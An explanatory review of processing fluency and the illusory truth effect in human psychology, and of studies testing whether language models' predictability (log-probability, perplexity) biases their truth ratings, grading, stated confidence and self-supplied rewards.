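# Processing fluency as a misleading truth cue in language models' self-evaluation

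## Processing fluency in people and predictability in language models

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person processes information, together with the feeling of that ease. People tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes only from clear print or from having encountered the statement before. Psychologists call the effect of repetition the illusory truth effect. Developers now use language models to make judgements too. They have models grade texts, report how sure they are of an answer, and, in some training methods, supply their own reward. A model can compute a probability for any text, which is higher when the text is closer to what the model has learned to expect. The question is whether this probability affects a model's judgement as ease affects a person's, so that the model mistakes predictable text for true or good text.

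### Ease as evidence

Relying on ease of processing is often sensible. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, points out that familiar material is easier to process than new material, and that coherent material is easier than material that contradicts itself. But people notice how easy something is to process without noticing why. For example, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read font expect the exercise itself to be hard.

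Psychologists distinguish perceptual fluency, which concerns the form of a stimulus, from conceptual fluency, which concerns its meaning. Conceptual fluency is closer to what a language model computes, because experimenters can raise it by making a word more predictable. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, mention experiments in which the word "trail" ended either a sentence about lost hikers, where readers expect it, or one about what a company was building, where they do not. Researchers usually measure fluency by how long a person takes to respond. According to *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*, quicker answers in reasoning tasks typically go with higher confidence.

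### Log-probability and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. This yields a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, on preferences between answers, and often on tasks that carry a reward for success. This also changes the probabilities, so the kind of answer the assistant has learned to write may be more predictable to it than ordinary prose from the web.

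If a model assigns the four tokens of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it, the probability of the whole text is their product, 1/64. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead. The log-probability of this text is the sum of the four natural logarithms, about −4.16. A value closer to zero means a more expected text. Surprisal is the negative of the log-probability, here 4.16. A long text has a lower log-probability than a short one simply because it has more tokens, so most studies divide by the number of tokens. The average surprisal here is 4.16/4 = 1.04 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.

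Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^1.04 = 2.83. It is equivalent to the number of equally likely options at each step that would produce the same average surprise. Sebastian Raschka notes in an explainer on perplexity that the base of the logarithm doesn't matter as long as the exponential uses the same base. In base two, the four surprises are 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits, the average is 1.5, and 2^1.5 is again 2.83.

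Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a text can be called predictable only for a particular model. It also depends on how much context the model has. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* notes that the same model typically has a lower perplexity on the same text when each prediction can draw on more of the preceding text.

The main reason to treat this number as a counterpart of ease is that it predicts how long people take to read. Readers spend more time on words with high surprisal, and Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite earlier work that found this relation in eleven languages. However, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that as models grow larger and more powerful, their surprisal captures less of the effect that probability has on reading time. A leading model's perplexity is thus an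 uncertain guide to how easy a person would find a text. This matters less here because the question is whether a model gives better marks to text that it finds predictable itself.

### Grading, stating confidence and supplying a reward

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer asks to score a text or to choose the better of two. One prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) instructs the model to act as a linguistic expert, ignore factual content, and rate the "fluency" of a text from 0 (word salad) to 4 (flawless). Here "fluency" has its usual meaning in language technology, which is how grammatical and natural a text is. Processing fluency is how easily a reader gets through the text. A judge should reward grammatical prose under this prompt, but giving a false answer higher marks for accuracy because it is smoothly worded would be an error.

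A model can also assess its own answers by stating how likely they are to be right, as in "I'm 70% sure". This is called verbalized confidence. Researchers can instead calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that confidence based on token probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbalized confidence does.

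Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, three in four of the answers it gives 75% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is computed by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

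*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives an example of how much calibration and discrimination can differ. One imaginary model reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Another model gets 80% right and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.16, because its confidence is off by 5 points on the right answers and 60 on the wrong ones. The second model would serve most users better, despite its worse calibration. Anyone claiming that predictable wording "distorts confidence" therefore needs to specify whether it worsens calibration or discrimination.

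The remaining kind of self-evaluation happens during training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward often comes from an outside check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem. An intrinsic reward instead comes from the model's own outputs or confidence, for instance from the average log-probability of the answer. If a wrong answer is predictable to the model, it can therefore receive a high reward, and training then makes it even more predictable.

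### When a cue misleads

Probability and ease are both cues, meaning information available to a judge that may indicate something the judge cannot observe directly. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes judgement in these terms, and *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* applies it to nurses, who must infer a patient's risk from clinical information. Cue validity is how well a cue predicts the truth, and cue use is how strongly the judge relies on it.

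Reber and Unkelbach work out what this means for fluency. Let *v* be the share of fluent statements that are true and *u* the share of fluent statements that a person judges true. If the person has nothing but fluency to go on, the share of fluent statements judged correctly is

*vu* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *u*).

With *v* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.6, this comes to 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. It stays above one half, the level expected from guessing, as long as most fluent statements are true and the person leans towards believing them. Reber and Unkelbach add that experiments usually make fluency and truth independent of each other. This sets *v* to one half, so a habit that may serve people well outside the laboratory looks like an error.

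Predictability is a somewhat valid cue to truth for language models as well. Cacioli asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters two sets of factual questions and sorted the answers by average log-probability, which the paper calls "a fluency measure". For Gemma-2, a Google model, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose from 31% in the least probable quarter of answers to 54%, 69% and then 86% in the most probable. The automatic scorer rejected some correct answers, so these percentages are probably too low, but accuracy rose from quarter to quarter for all four models on both sets of questions. Greater confidence in more probable answers is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to call a model biased.

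A cue misleads a judge if it changes the judgement while truth or quality stays the same, or if the judge relies on it more than its validity warrants. The invented figures below show why the definition needs both conditions, and why a simple correlation cannot establish either. Two judges mark the same 200 texts as true or false.

| Texts | Number | Judge A marks as true | Judge B marks as true |
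|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, true | 80 | 80% | 90% |
| Predictable, false | 20 | 30% | 40% |
| Unpredictable, true | 40 | 80% | 70% |
| Unpredictable, false | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| All predictable | 100 | 70% | 80% |
| All unpredictable | 100 | 50% | 40% |

Judge A accepts 80% of true texts and 30% of false ones, regardless of how predictable they are. It still accepts 70% of the predictable texts and only 50% of the unpredictable ones, because more of the predictable texts are true. A researcher who looked only at the bottom two rows would find a clear correlation between probability and score and might report a bias that does not exist. Differences in quality can create the same false impression, because good writing is often predictable.

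Judge B does respond to predictability. It accepts 40% of the predictable false texts and 20% of the other false texts, and the gap is also 20 points among true texts. Comparing texts of equal truth or quality in this way is called the fixed-quality test. Judge B is still more accurate on these texts, getting 160 of the 200 right against Judge A's 152, because predictability is a valid cue here. The proportions could be reversed, with 40 true texts among the hundred predictable ones and 80 among the hundred unpredictable ones, as might happen in a collection of popular misconceptions and their awkwardly worded corrections. Judge A would still get 152 right, but Judge B would get only 144, because it would still favor predictable texts even though they were now less often true.

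A failed fixed-quality test therefore shows that predictability affects the judge's evaluations independently of quality. Whether this effect is harmful depends on the texts the judge evaluates and the other evidence it has. An LLM judge can read the whole text and often work out whether the content is right, so predictability should count only to the extent that it adds information to that assessment.

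Holding quality fixed is difficult in practice. One approach is to reword a text so that its probability changes but its content doesn't, though the new wording may also be less clear. Another is to compare the judge's scores with human ratings. These are an imperfect standard because, as *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns, ease of processing also affects how people rate machine-written text. An answer key avoids that problem, but answer keys exist mostly for factual and mathematical tasks.

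Probabilities are also hard to compare between texts with different content. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that the probability of a sentence depends on both how likely people are to express its message and how well formed it is. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to the correct sentence "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. On 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, differences in probability correlated with human judgements within closely matched pairs, but probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences were unrelated. A difference in perplexity between two essays on different subjects may likewise reflect the subjects more than the writing.

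### Limits of the analogy

Psychologists define fluency as an experience, but the definition of log-probability does not require one, and a model's scores can shift with predictability even if the model feels nothing. A standard model also does not slow down over difficult text as a reader does, because it passes every token through the same number of layers, the successive stages of its computation.

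Probability is also only one possible measure of processing fluency in a model. Riccio and Maturo looked at the layers around which a model's prediction of each word takes shape. Across 81,957 words from eight collections of English reading data, people took longer to read words whose predictions settled in later layers than equally surprising words whose predictions settled early. The effect was small and varied between collections, but it suggests that the final probability misses part of what makes text hard to read. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) tests other measures, including the model's uncertainty over possible next tokens and the number of layers it takes to reach a decision. A study that finds no effect of perplexity does not rule out an effect of these measures.

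It is also unclear how much a model's answers draw on its own probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models gave to the same sentences. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). A model's replies also matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Binder and colleagues, by contrast, found that models fine-tuned for the task predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. A judge's scores could therefore track its log-probabilities without being based on them, since training on similar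 text could have shaped both.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) considers why a model might rate a statement as truer after earlier exposure to it. Exposure could leave a trace of familiarity in the model's internal activity that makes the label "true" more likely, which would be comparable to fluency in people. It could also change the model's weights or internal state in a way that favours "true" directly, without any signal of ease. Both routes lead to the same ratings, so distinguishing them requires experiments that measure or alter what happens inside the model.

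## People judge repeated statements to be truer

Repetition makes a statement easier to process without giving anyone a new reason to believe it, so researchers can use it to test whether people mistake ease for truth. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the first such experiment in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. They collected plausible statements that most college students were unlikely to know, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts. Examples include the true statement "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and the false statement "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (capybaras are rodents). In three sessions two weeks apart, participants rated how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. Some statements appeared in every session. Ratings rose for these, whether true or false, and stayed level for the rest.

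Most later experiments have two phases. Participants first read a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. Experimenters usually rotate the statements so that each one is repeated for some participants and new for others. The sentence and its truth then stay the same, and only the reader's earlier exposure differs.

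### How large the effect is

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. They estimated an effect of g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they call small. Hedges' g is the difference between the average scores for repeated and new statements, divided by the standard deviation. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random score for a repeated statement would be higher than a random score for a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

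Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, analysed 567 people's ratings of trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. A shift of 0.38 points could sway someone who is undecided, but it won't turn disbelief into conviction.

The figure of 0.37 already includes a correction for publication bias. An earlier review had found that a suspiciously high 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results. Ye and colleagues also found that small studies tended to report larger effects, and that small studies with null results were scarce. Their correction depends on its assumptions, and they had to estimate much missing information, including standard deviations for 136 of the effect sizes. Different ways of doing this gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.44. The effect's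 existence is still not in much doubt. Henderson and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data, found it at every delay they tried, from no delay to one month, though it shrank as the delay grew.

The effect also varied a lot around the average. It was 0.17 for news headlines and 0.41 for ordinary trivia and knowledge statements. The estimates for true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33) did not differ reliably.

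Nearly all these studies repeated a statement three times or fewer. Hassan and Barber (2021) repeated statements up to 27 times in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. In the first session, participants rated how interesting the statements were. A week later, they rated how truthful the statements were, from 1 to 6. The table gives the average truth ratings.

| Times shown in the first session | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
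|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (51 people) | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Experiment 2 (57 people) | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier showing produced half of the total rise in truth ratings. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, and beyond nine showings the differences were no longer statistically significant. Hassan and Barber used only true statements to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs, but they expected the same curve for false statements that participants could not check. Repetition can also backfire when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which a newspaper interview repeated one claim about microcredit up to seven times, and readers who noticed the repetition trusted the speaker less.

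### When people know better

Repetition makes statements seem truer even when they concern subjects people know about, as Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*. Psychologists had long assumed that the effect works only where people don't know the answer. On that view, repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" should not make it seem truer to a reader who knows that the Pacific is larger.

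Repetition also makes claims seem truer to people who hold strong opinions against them. Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, showed climate claims to people who accept climate science. These people rated sceptical claims as less true than scientific ones. Seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its truth rating by 0.48 points on a six-point scale in one experiment and by 0.63 in another. Ratings of scientific claims rose about as much.

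Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of the order in which people use knowledge and ease. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory for the answer and relies on ease only if the search fails. In the ease-first model, the person sometimes judges by ease before consulting any knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that someone knows the truth about 60% of the statements and guesses "true" half the time on the rest. Without any influence from ease, this person accepts 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones. Suppose also that, after repetition, ease has a 20% chance of leading the person to answer "true" whenever it comes into play.

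| | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statements | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 84% | 24% | 60 points |
| Repeated, ease first | 84% | 36% | 48 points |

In the knowledge-first model, repetition makes the person more willing to say "true" but no worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the ease-first model, repetition makes the person worse at this too, because they rely on ease instead of knowledge they have. An LLM judge often has relevant knowledge too, so the same distinction would apply to any effect that predictable wording has on its judgments.

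The data of Fazio and colleagues fitted the ease-first model, and this was the standard interpretation for a decade, but it is now disputed. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) identifies two problems with the original knowledge-first model: different parameter settings gave identical predictions, and the model assumed that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths. Once both were corrected, the two models fitted seven existing data sets about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people then added blatantly false statements, for which the models' predictions differ most. Repetition raised acceptance of these by only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths, and the knowledge-first model fitted much better. A follow-up experiment gave less clear results. Hints that helped participants recall the relevant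 facts made them far more accurate but did not change the size of the repetition effect.

Three experiments in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026), which varied the share of true statements, instead favoured a loss of discrimination. But Schmidt and Heck could not reject the alternative once they allowed people to know more about true statements than about false ones. So knowledge does not remove the effect, though it may well shrink it, and nobody has settled whether repetition overrides what people know or affects their judgment only when they know nothing.

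### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to process, but also leaves memories of it and possibly the thought that somebody vouched for it. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) isolated ease by varying the colour of the print instead of repeating statements. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily legible blue or red and others in less legible green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the less legible statements true at chance level, and the legible ones true significantly more often than chance. Since the colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true, Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

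Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies with high-contrast and low-contrast statements. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so contrast did affect ease of processing, but it did not change their judgements of truth. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their results with the published studies, the effect of colour contrast on truth judgements looked less robust than researchers had thought.

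Colour contrast generally has a weaker effect than repetition, but this may be because a change of colour produces less ease than a repetition does. Testing whether ease of understanding matters more than ease of seeing would require matching the two for the amount of ease they produce. Other manipulations support the original finding. For example, Hassan and Barber cite work in which people rated statements as truer when they came in speech that was easy to understand. Still, there is less evidence for ease on its own than for repetition, so a theory that explains the whole illusory truth effect by ease relies partly on the weaker set of experiments.

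### Ease and confidence

People also judge how sure they are of an answer by how easily it comes to mind. In 1993 the psychologists Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay had participants read lists of words before answering general-knowledge questions. The lists included both correct answers and related but wrong ones. Participants gave the answers they had read faster, more often and with more confidence than they otherwise would have, even when those answers were wrong. Having just seen an answer made it come to mind easily, and participants took that ease as a sign that they knew it.

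Repeated statements show the same pattern. In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024) analysed 29,490 judgements by 247 people in three data sets. Participants first sorted statements into subject categories. Ten minutes later they judged 30 of those statements and 30 new ones as true or false. After each judgement they rated their confidence from 1 (very uncertain) to 6 (very certain). A week later they did the same with other statements.

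After ten minutes, repetition raised confidence by 0.74, 0.75 and 0.62 points in the three data sets, a substantial rise given that new statements averaged around 3. After a week, the rise was between 0.15 and 0.30 points. It did not differ systematically between true and false statements, so the extra confidence was not specific to correct answers. Because the material was so hard, repetition mostly made people surer of judgements that were little better than guesses.

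More surprisingly, repetition also raised participants' confidence when they judged a statement false, by 0.41 points in the first data set, compared with 0.80 when they judged it true. If ease of processing worked only as a sign of truth, people who rejected a statement that was easy to process should have felt less sure. Ease seems to also make people surer of whatever judgement they reach. This fits the finding in the title of another paper, *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*. A study that measures only truth ratings can therefore miss part of repetition's effect.

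### Why repetition makes statements seem true

The most common explanation is misattribution. Readers find a repeated statement easy to process, don't realize that this is because they have seen it before, and attribute the ease to the statement itself. How easy a statement feels also seems to depend on the statements around it. Stump, Voss and Rummel cite an experiment that found the effect only when participants saw easy and difficult statements mixed together.

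The psychologist Christian Unkelbach proposes that people learn to associate ease with truth because the statements they find easy to process usually turn out to be true. This would explain why ease suggests truth in particular, which misattribution does not. If the association is learned, training should be able to reverse it, and Unkelbach tested this in 2007. He trained participants on statements where the easily legible ones were false and the faint ones were true. Afterwards, they treated ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from a different source than in training.

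Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), however, found that people who had learned through colour contrast that easy-to-read statements were false did not apply the lesson to repeated statements. The reversal was also harder to teach with repetition than with colour. Repetition may be a stronger cue because people have more experience with it, or it may affect judgments of truth in some way other than making statements easier to process.

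According to Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, a statement seems true when its parts call up many associations in memory and those associations fit together. Stump, Voss and Rummel illustrate this with two claims about the world's largest bird of prey. The claim that it is the California Condor fits what most people vaguely know, since they think of condors as large. The claim that it is the California Sparrow Hawk calls up just as many associations, but they clash. Repetition strengthens the connections between the parts of a statement, and in this theory ease of processing is a by-product of those connections.

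Contradictions can help separate the effects of ease and coherence. After someone reads a statement, its contradiction should be easier to process than an entirely new sentence because it uses many of the same concepts. If only ease mattered, the contradiction would also seem truer. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements but rated the contradictions as less true, which is hard to explain by ease. Mikell and Powell note that nobody had warned the participants that the earlier statements might be false, so they may have taken them for facts.

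A simpler possibility is that people believe what they read by default. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people first believe any idea they entertain, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Mikell and Powell tested whether reading a statement changes people's beliefs about other statements that it implies or rules out. Some participants read that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. The later test included the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. The two sentences share little wording, and a reader has to reason from one to the other to see that they conflict. In three preregistered experiments with 1,020 people, reading such premises shifted the ratings of statements they implied or ruled out. A feeling of ease is unlikely to explain that shift, so at least part of the effect looks like a real change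 of belief, though Mikell and Powell accept that ease also contributes.

A more detailed analysis of response times suggests that these explanations can all be partly right. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, here "true" or "false". The model separates the speed of the build-up from any head start for one of the answers, and from the time spent reading and pressing the key. In an experiment with 75 people, repetition made participants read faster, start closer to "true", and build up evidence for "true" more quickly. In a second experiment, 81 people read a question and then judged a one-word answer to it. When the model covered only the time after the answer appeared, the head start remained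 but the faster build-up did not. Participants may already have been gathering evidence while they read the question.

### Whether the cue deserves its influence

Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on fluency is useful as long as most statements that are easy to process are true. Mikell and Powell give a reason to think most of them are. If a statement sounds familiar, somebody has probably said it before, and people mostly try to say true things.

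*Truth feels easy* provides more direct evidence from five experiments with a total of 712 participants. People found true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones. One experiment showed that the difference did not depend on how familiar the statements were.

This supports the defence only up to a point. In a large replication, true statements seemed more legible than false ones only when participants knew which were true. So statements feel easy when a person already believes them. That makes ease a valid cue for people whose beliefs are mostly right, but those people could have consulted their beliefs directly. On unfamiliar trivia, where a cue would be most useful, this link between truth and ease doesn't help, so the defence has to rest on the argument that familiar statements have usually come from honest speakers.

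There is also little sign that people rely less on ease of processing when it is a worse guide to truth. Ye and colleagues checked whether the effect was smaller in experiments with a larger share of false statements and found no relation, though the estimate was imprecise (a slope of −0.02, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.35). Participants in these experiments usually get no feedback, so they have little chance to discover that ease doesn't help them identify true statements. Participants in Unkelbach's training had that chance and learned to distrust ease.

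### What weakens the effect

The most useful intervention is to have people judge whether statements are true when they first read them. Ye and colleagues found that the average effect of repetition was then 0.10, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 0.42 when participants did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read the statements. Perhaps judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people later rely less on how easy a statement is to process. Judging truth helps less if they lack that knowledge. Hassan and Barber mention a study in which checking facts at first exposure reduced the effect, at least for people who knew enough to check them. The benefit also seems to wear off after about two days.

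Information that a statement is false reduces the effect of repetition even more on average. The effect was 0.43 without any cue and −0.18 when people received such information at first exposure, meaning that they rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The kind of cue seems to matter a great deal. Compared with giving no cue, telling participants at the end of the first phase which statements were false lowered the effect by 1.12, and marking a source as unreliable lowered it by 0.73. Plain labels such as "disputed" or "false" made no reliable difference (a change of 0.04). These comparisons are between different studies, and some rest on very few results (seven effect sizes for the delayed feedback and five for the labels), so the ranking could easily change.

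General warnings reduce the effect much less. When people were told before the first reading that some statements might be false, the effect was 0.34, compared with 0.44 without the warning, but the difference was not reliable. A warning just before the test made no difference (0.38 against 0.37). Individual experiments have found that warnings help, so they may work under some conditions, but these results give little reason to expect that adding a line of caution to an LLM judge's prompt would correct it. Paying people for accurate answers does not remove the effect either.

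Henderson and colleagues note that if repetition is conspicuous enough, people may attribute a statement's ease of processing to the repetition and not take it as a sign of truth. Two earlier experiments they describe gave opposite results. One found that repetition had no effect on judged truth after ten minutes, when people would remember the statements well, but a clear effect after a week. The other found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Their own much larger study found the strongest effect immediately, when the repetition must have been most obvious. People may discount the ease when they know its source, but this knowledge does not reliably protect them, and there is no settled figure for how much it helps.

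Researchers also hoped that making text harder to read would make people think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues reported that students solved more trick mathematics problems when the problems appeared in a faint, hard-to-read font. Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and reported in 2015 that the font made people slightly slower but had no effect on how many problems they solved.

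## Language models rating repeated statements

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023), Lewis Griffin and colleagues ran the usual repetition experiment on a language model. They wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and gave the same rating task to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, a now-retired version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Participants rated 32 statements in a first phase and 32 in a second, and half of the second set repeated statements from the first. Because the model kept nothing from one prompt to the next, Griffin and colleagues opened the second prompt with a list of the earlier statements and the model's ratings of them.

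Participants rated each statement from 1 to 6 for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). The last three scales help distinguish an effect on truth judgements from the mere exposure effect, the tendency of people to like things more once they have encountered them before. If repetition also makes a statement seem more interesting, important and cheerful, the rise in its truth rating may only be part of a general liking for the familiar. If only the truth rating rises, repetition is affecting judgements of truth in particular.

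Repetition raised truth ratings from both people and the model, but it did not reliably change either's ratings on the other three scales. For a statement in the middle of the scale, repetition added 0.26 points to people's truth ratings and 0.54 to the model's, though the model's figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.95). People and the model could still rate the same statement very differently. The model gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average of 6.0, "definitely true", while people gave it 2.0.

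The effect disappeared in both groups when participants had already rated the statement for truth in the first phase. In people, this fits other evidence that judging truth at first reading weakens the effect. The model, however, could simply have repeated its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt.

### Four newer models

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, gave the same 100 statements to four small models: Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The statements were not available online, so the models are unlikely to have learned them word for word in training. The researchers count 65 of the statements as false, 25 as true and 10 as opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer".

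Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people on social media, and Bouleimen and colleagues tested whether these simulated users share a well-known human bias. They told each model that it was a Twitter/X user and showed it five news feeds of four tweets each. For every tweet, the model chose whether to reshare it, comment on it or do nothing. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 tweets appeared once each. Then, in the same conversation, the model rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 on one of Griffin's four scales.

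The study tested three open models at two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token) and GPT-5-nano at one, for seven combinations of model and temperature. Each combination was tested with 4 scales, 100 statements, 10 random sets of filler tweets and 3 identical runs. Each run produced four ratings, for a total of 336,000.

To describe the effect of repetition, they fitted a line to the 100 statements for each model and scale:

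*r′* = *r* + offset + (*r* − 4) × tilt.

Here *r* is a statement's average rating when it is new, *r′* is its average when repeated, and 4 is the midpoint of the scale. The offset is the change for a statement that starts at the midpoint. The tilt shows whether the change depends on the starting point. For truth ratings from Gemma at the higher temperature, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A statement that Gemma rates 2 ("probably false") when new should therefore rise to

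2 + 0.868 + (−2) × (−0.365) = 3.60,

which is more than halfway from "possibly false" to "uncertain". A statement that starts at 6 should rise only to 6.14. The gap between the two shrinks from 4 points to about 2.5, so repetition makes Gemma more accepting overall and also less able to separate claims it would normally doubt from claims it would normally believe. This resembles the loss of discrimination that some psychologists find in people. Part of it may be an artefact, because statements that happen to get unusually low ratings the first time tend to score higher the next.

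The offsets for truth at the same temperature were 0.91 for Qwen, 0.26 for Llama and −0.06 for GPT-5-nano, the last not reliably different from zero. A second analysis covered all models and scales together and estimated the average difference between repeated and new statements:

| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
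| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

The rise of about one point in Gemma and Qwen is comparable to what Hassan and Barber found in people after five showings.

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its ratings on any other scale. They attribute Qwen's results to mere exposure, since all its ratings rose and importance rose most. GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth and rated repeated statements slightly less interesting. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, while its ratings on the other three scales fell.

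Gemma and Qwen differ less than these labels suggest. Gemma's ratings of importance and sentiment also rose by more than half a point, which did not happen with people or with text-davinci-003. Its truth ratings rose only about 0.3 points more than its sentiment ratings, and points on the two scales are hard to compare. In Qwen, truth rose more than interest and sentiment did, so its classification depends on importance alone. Importance is also an awkward control in this experiment. Seeing the same claim in every feed is some reason to think it matters to people on the platform, and a model could raise its importance rating for that reason even if familiarity itself had no effect.

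On the ten opinion statements, Gemma's truth effect disappeared (−0.10, not significant) and Qwen's halved to +0.50. Ten statements are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that Gemma doesn't simply give higher ratings to every statement it has seen before.

The 336,000 ratings make the results look more certain than they are. Far fewer of them are independent, because temperature made no difference and the three identical runs gave practically the same ratings. The second analysis still counted the identical runs separately. The effects in Gemma and Qwen are big enough for this not to matter, but Llama's effect of 0.10 is less secure. The surrounding tweets accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the statements themselves, while repetition, scale and model together accounted for 6.4%.

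### Ease, imitation or evidence

These experiments measured the models' truth ratings but not how predictable the statements were to them. A sentence presumably becomes much more predictable to all four models once it has appeared five times in the conversation, yet truth ratings rose substantially only in Gemma and Qwen. Predictability alone is therefore not enough to make a model call a statement true. It could still have caused the rise in Gemma and Qwen if those models learned to treat it as a sign of truth and the others did not, but several other explanations fit the ratings.

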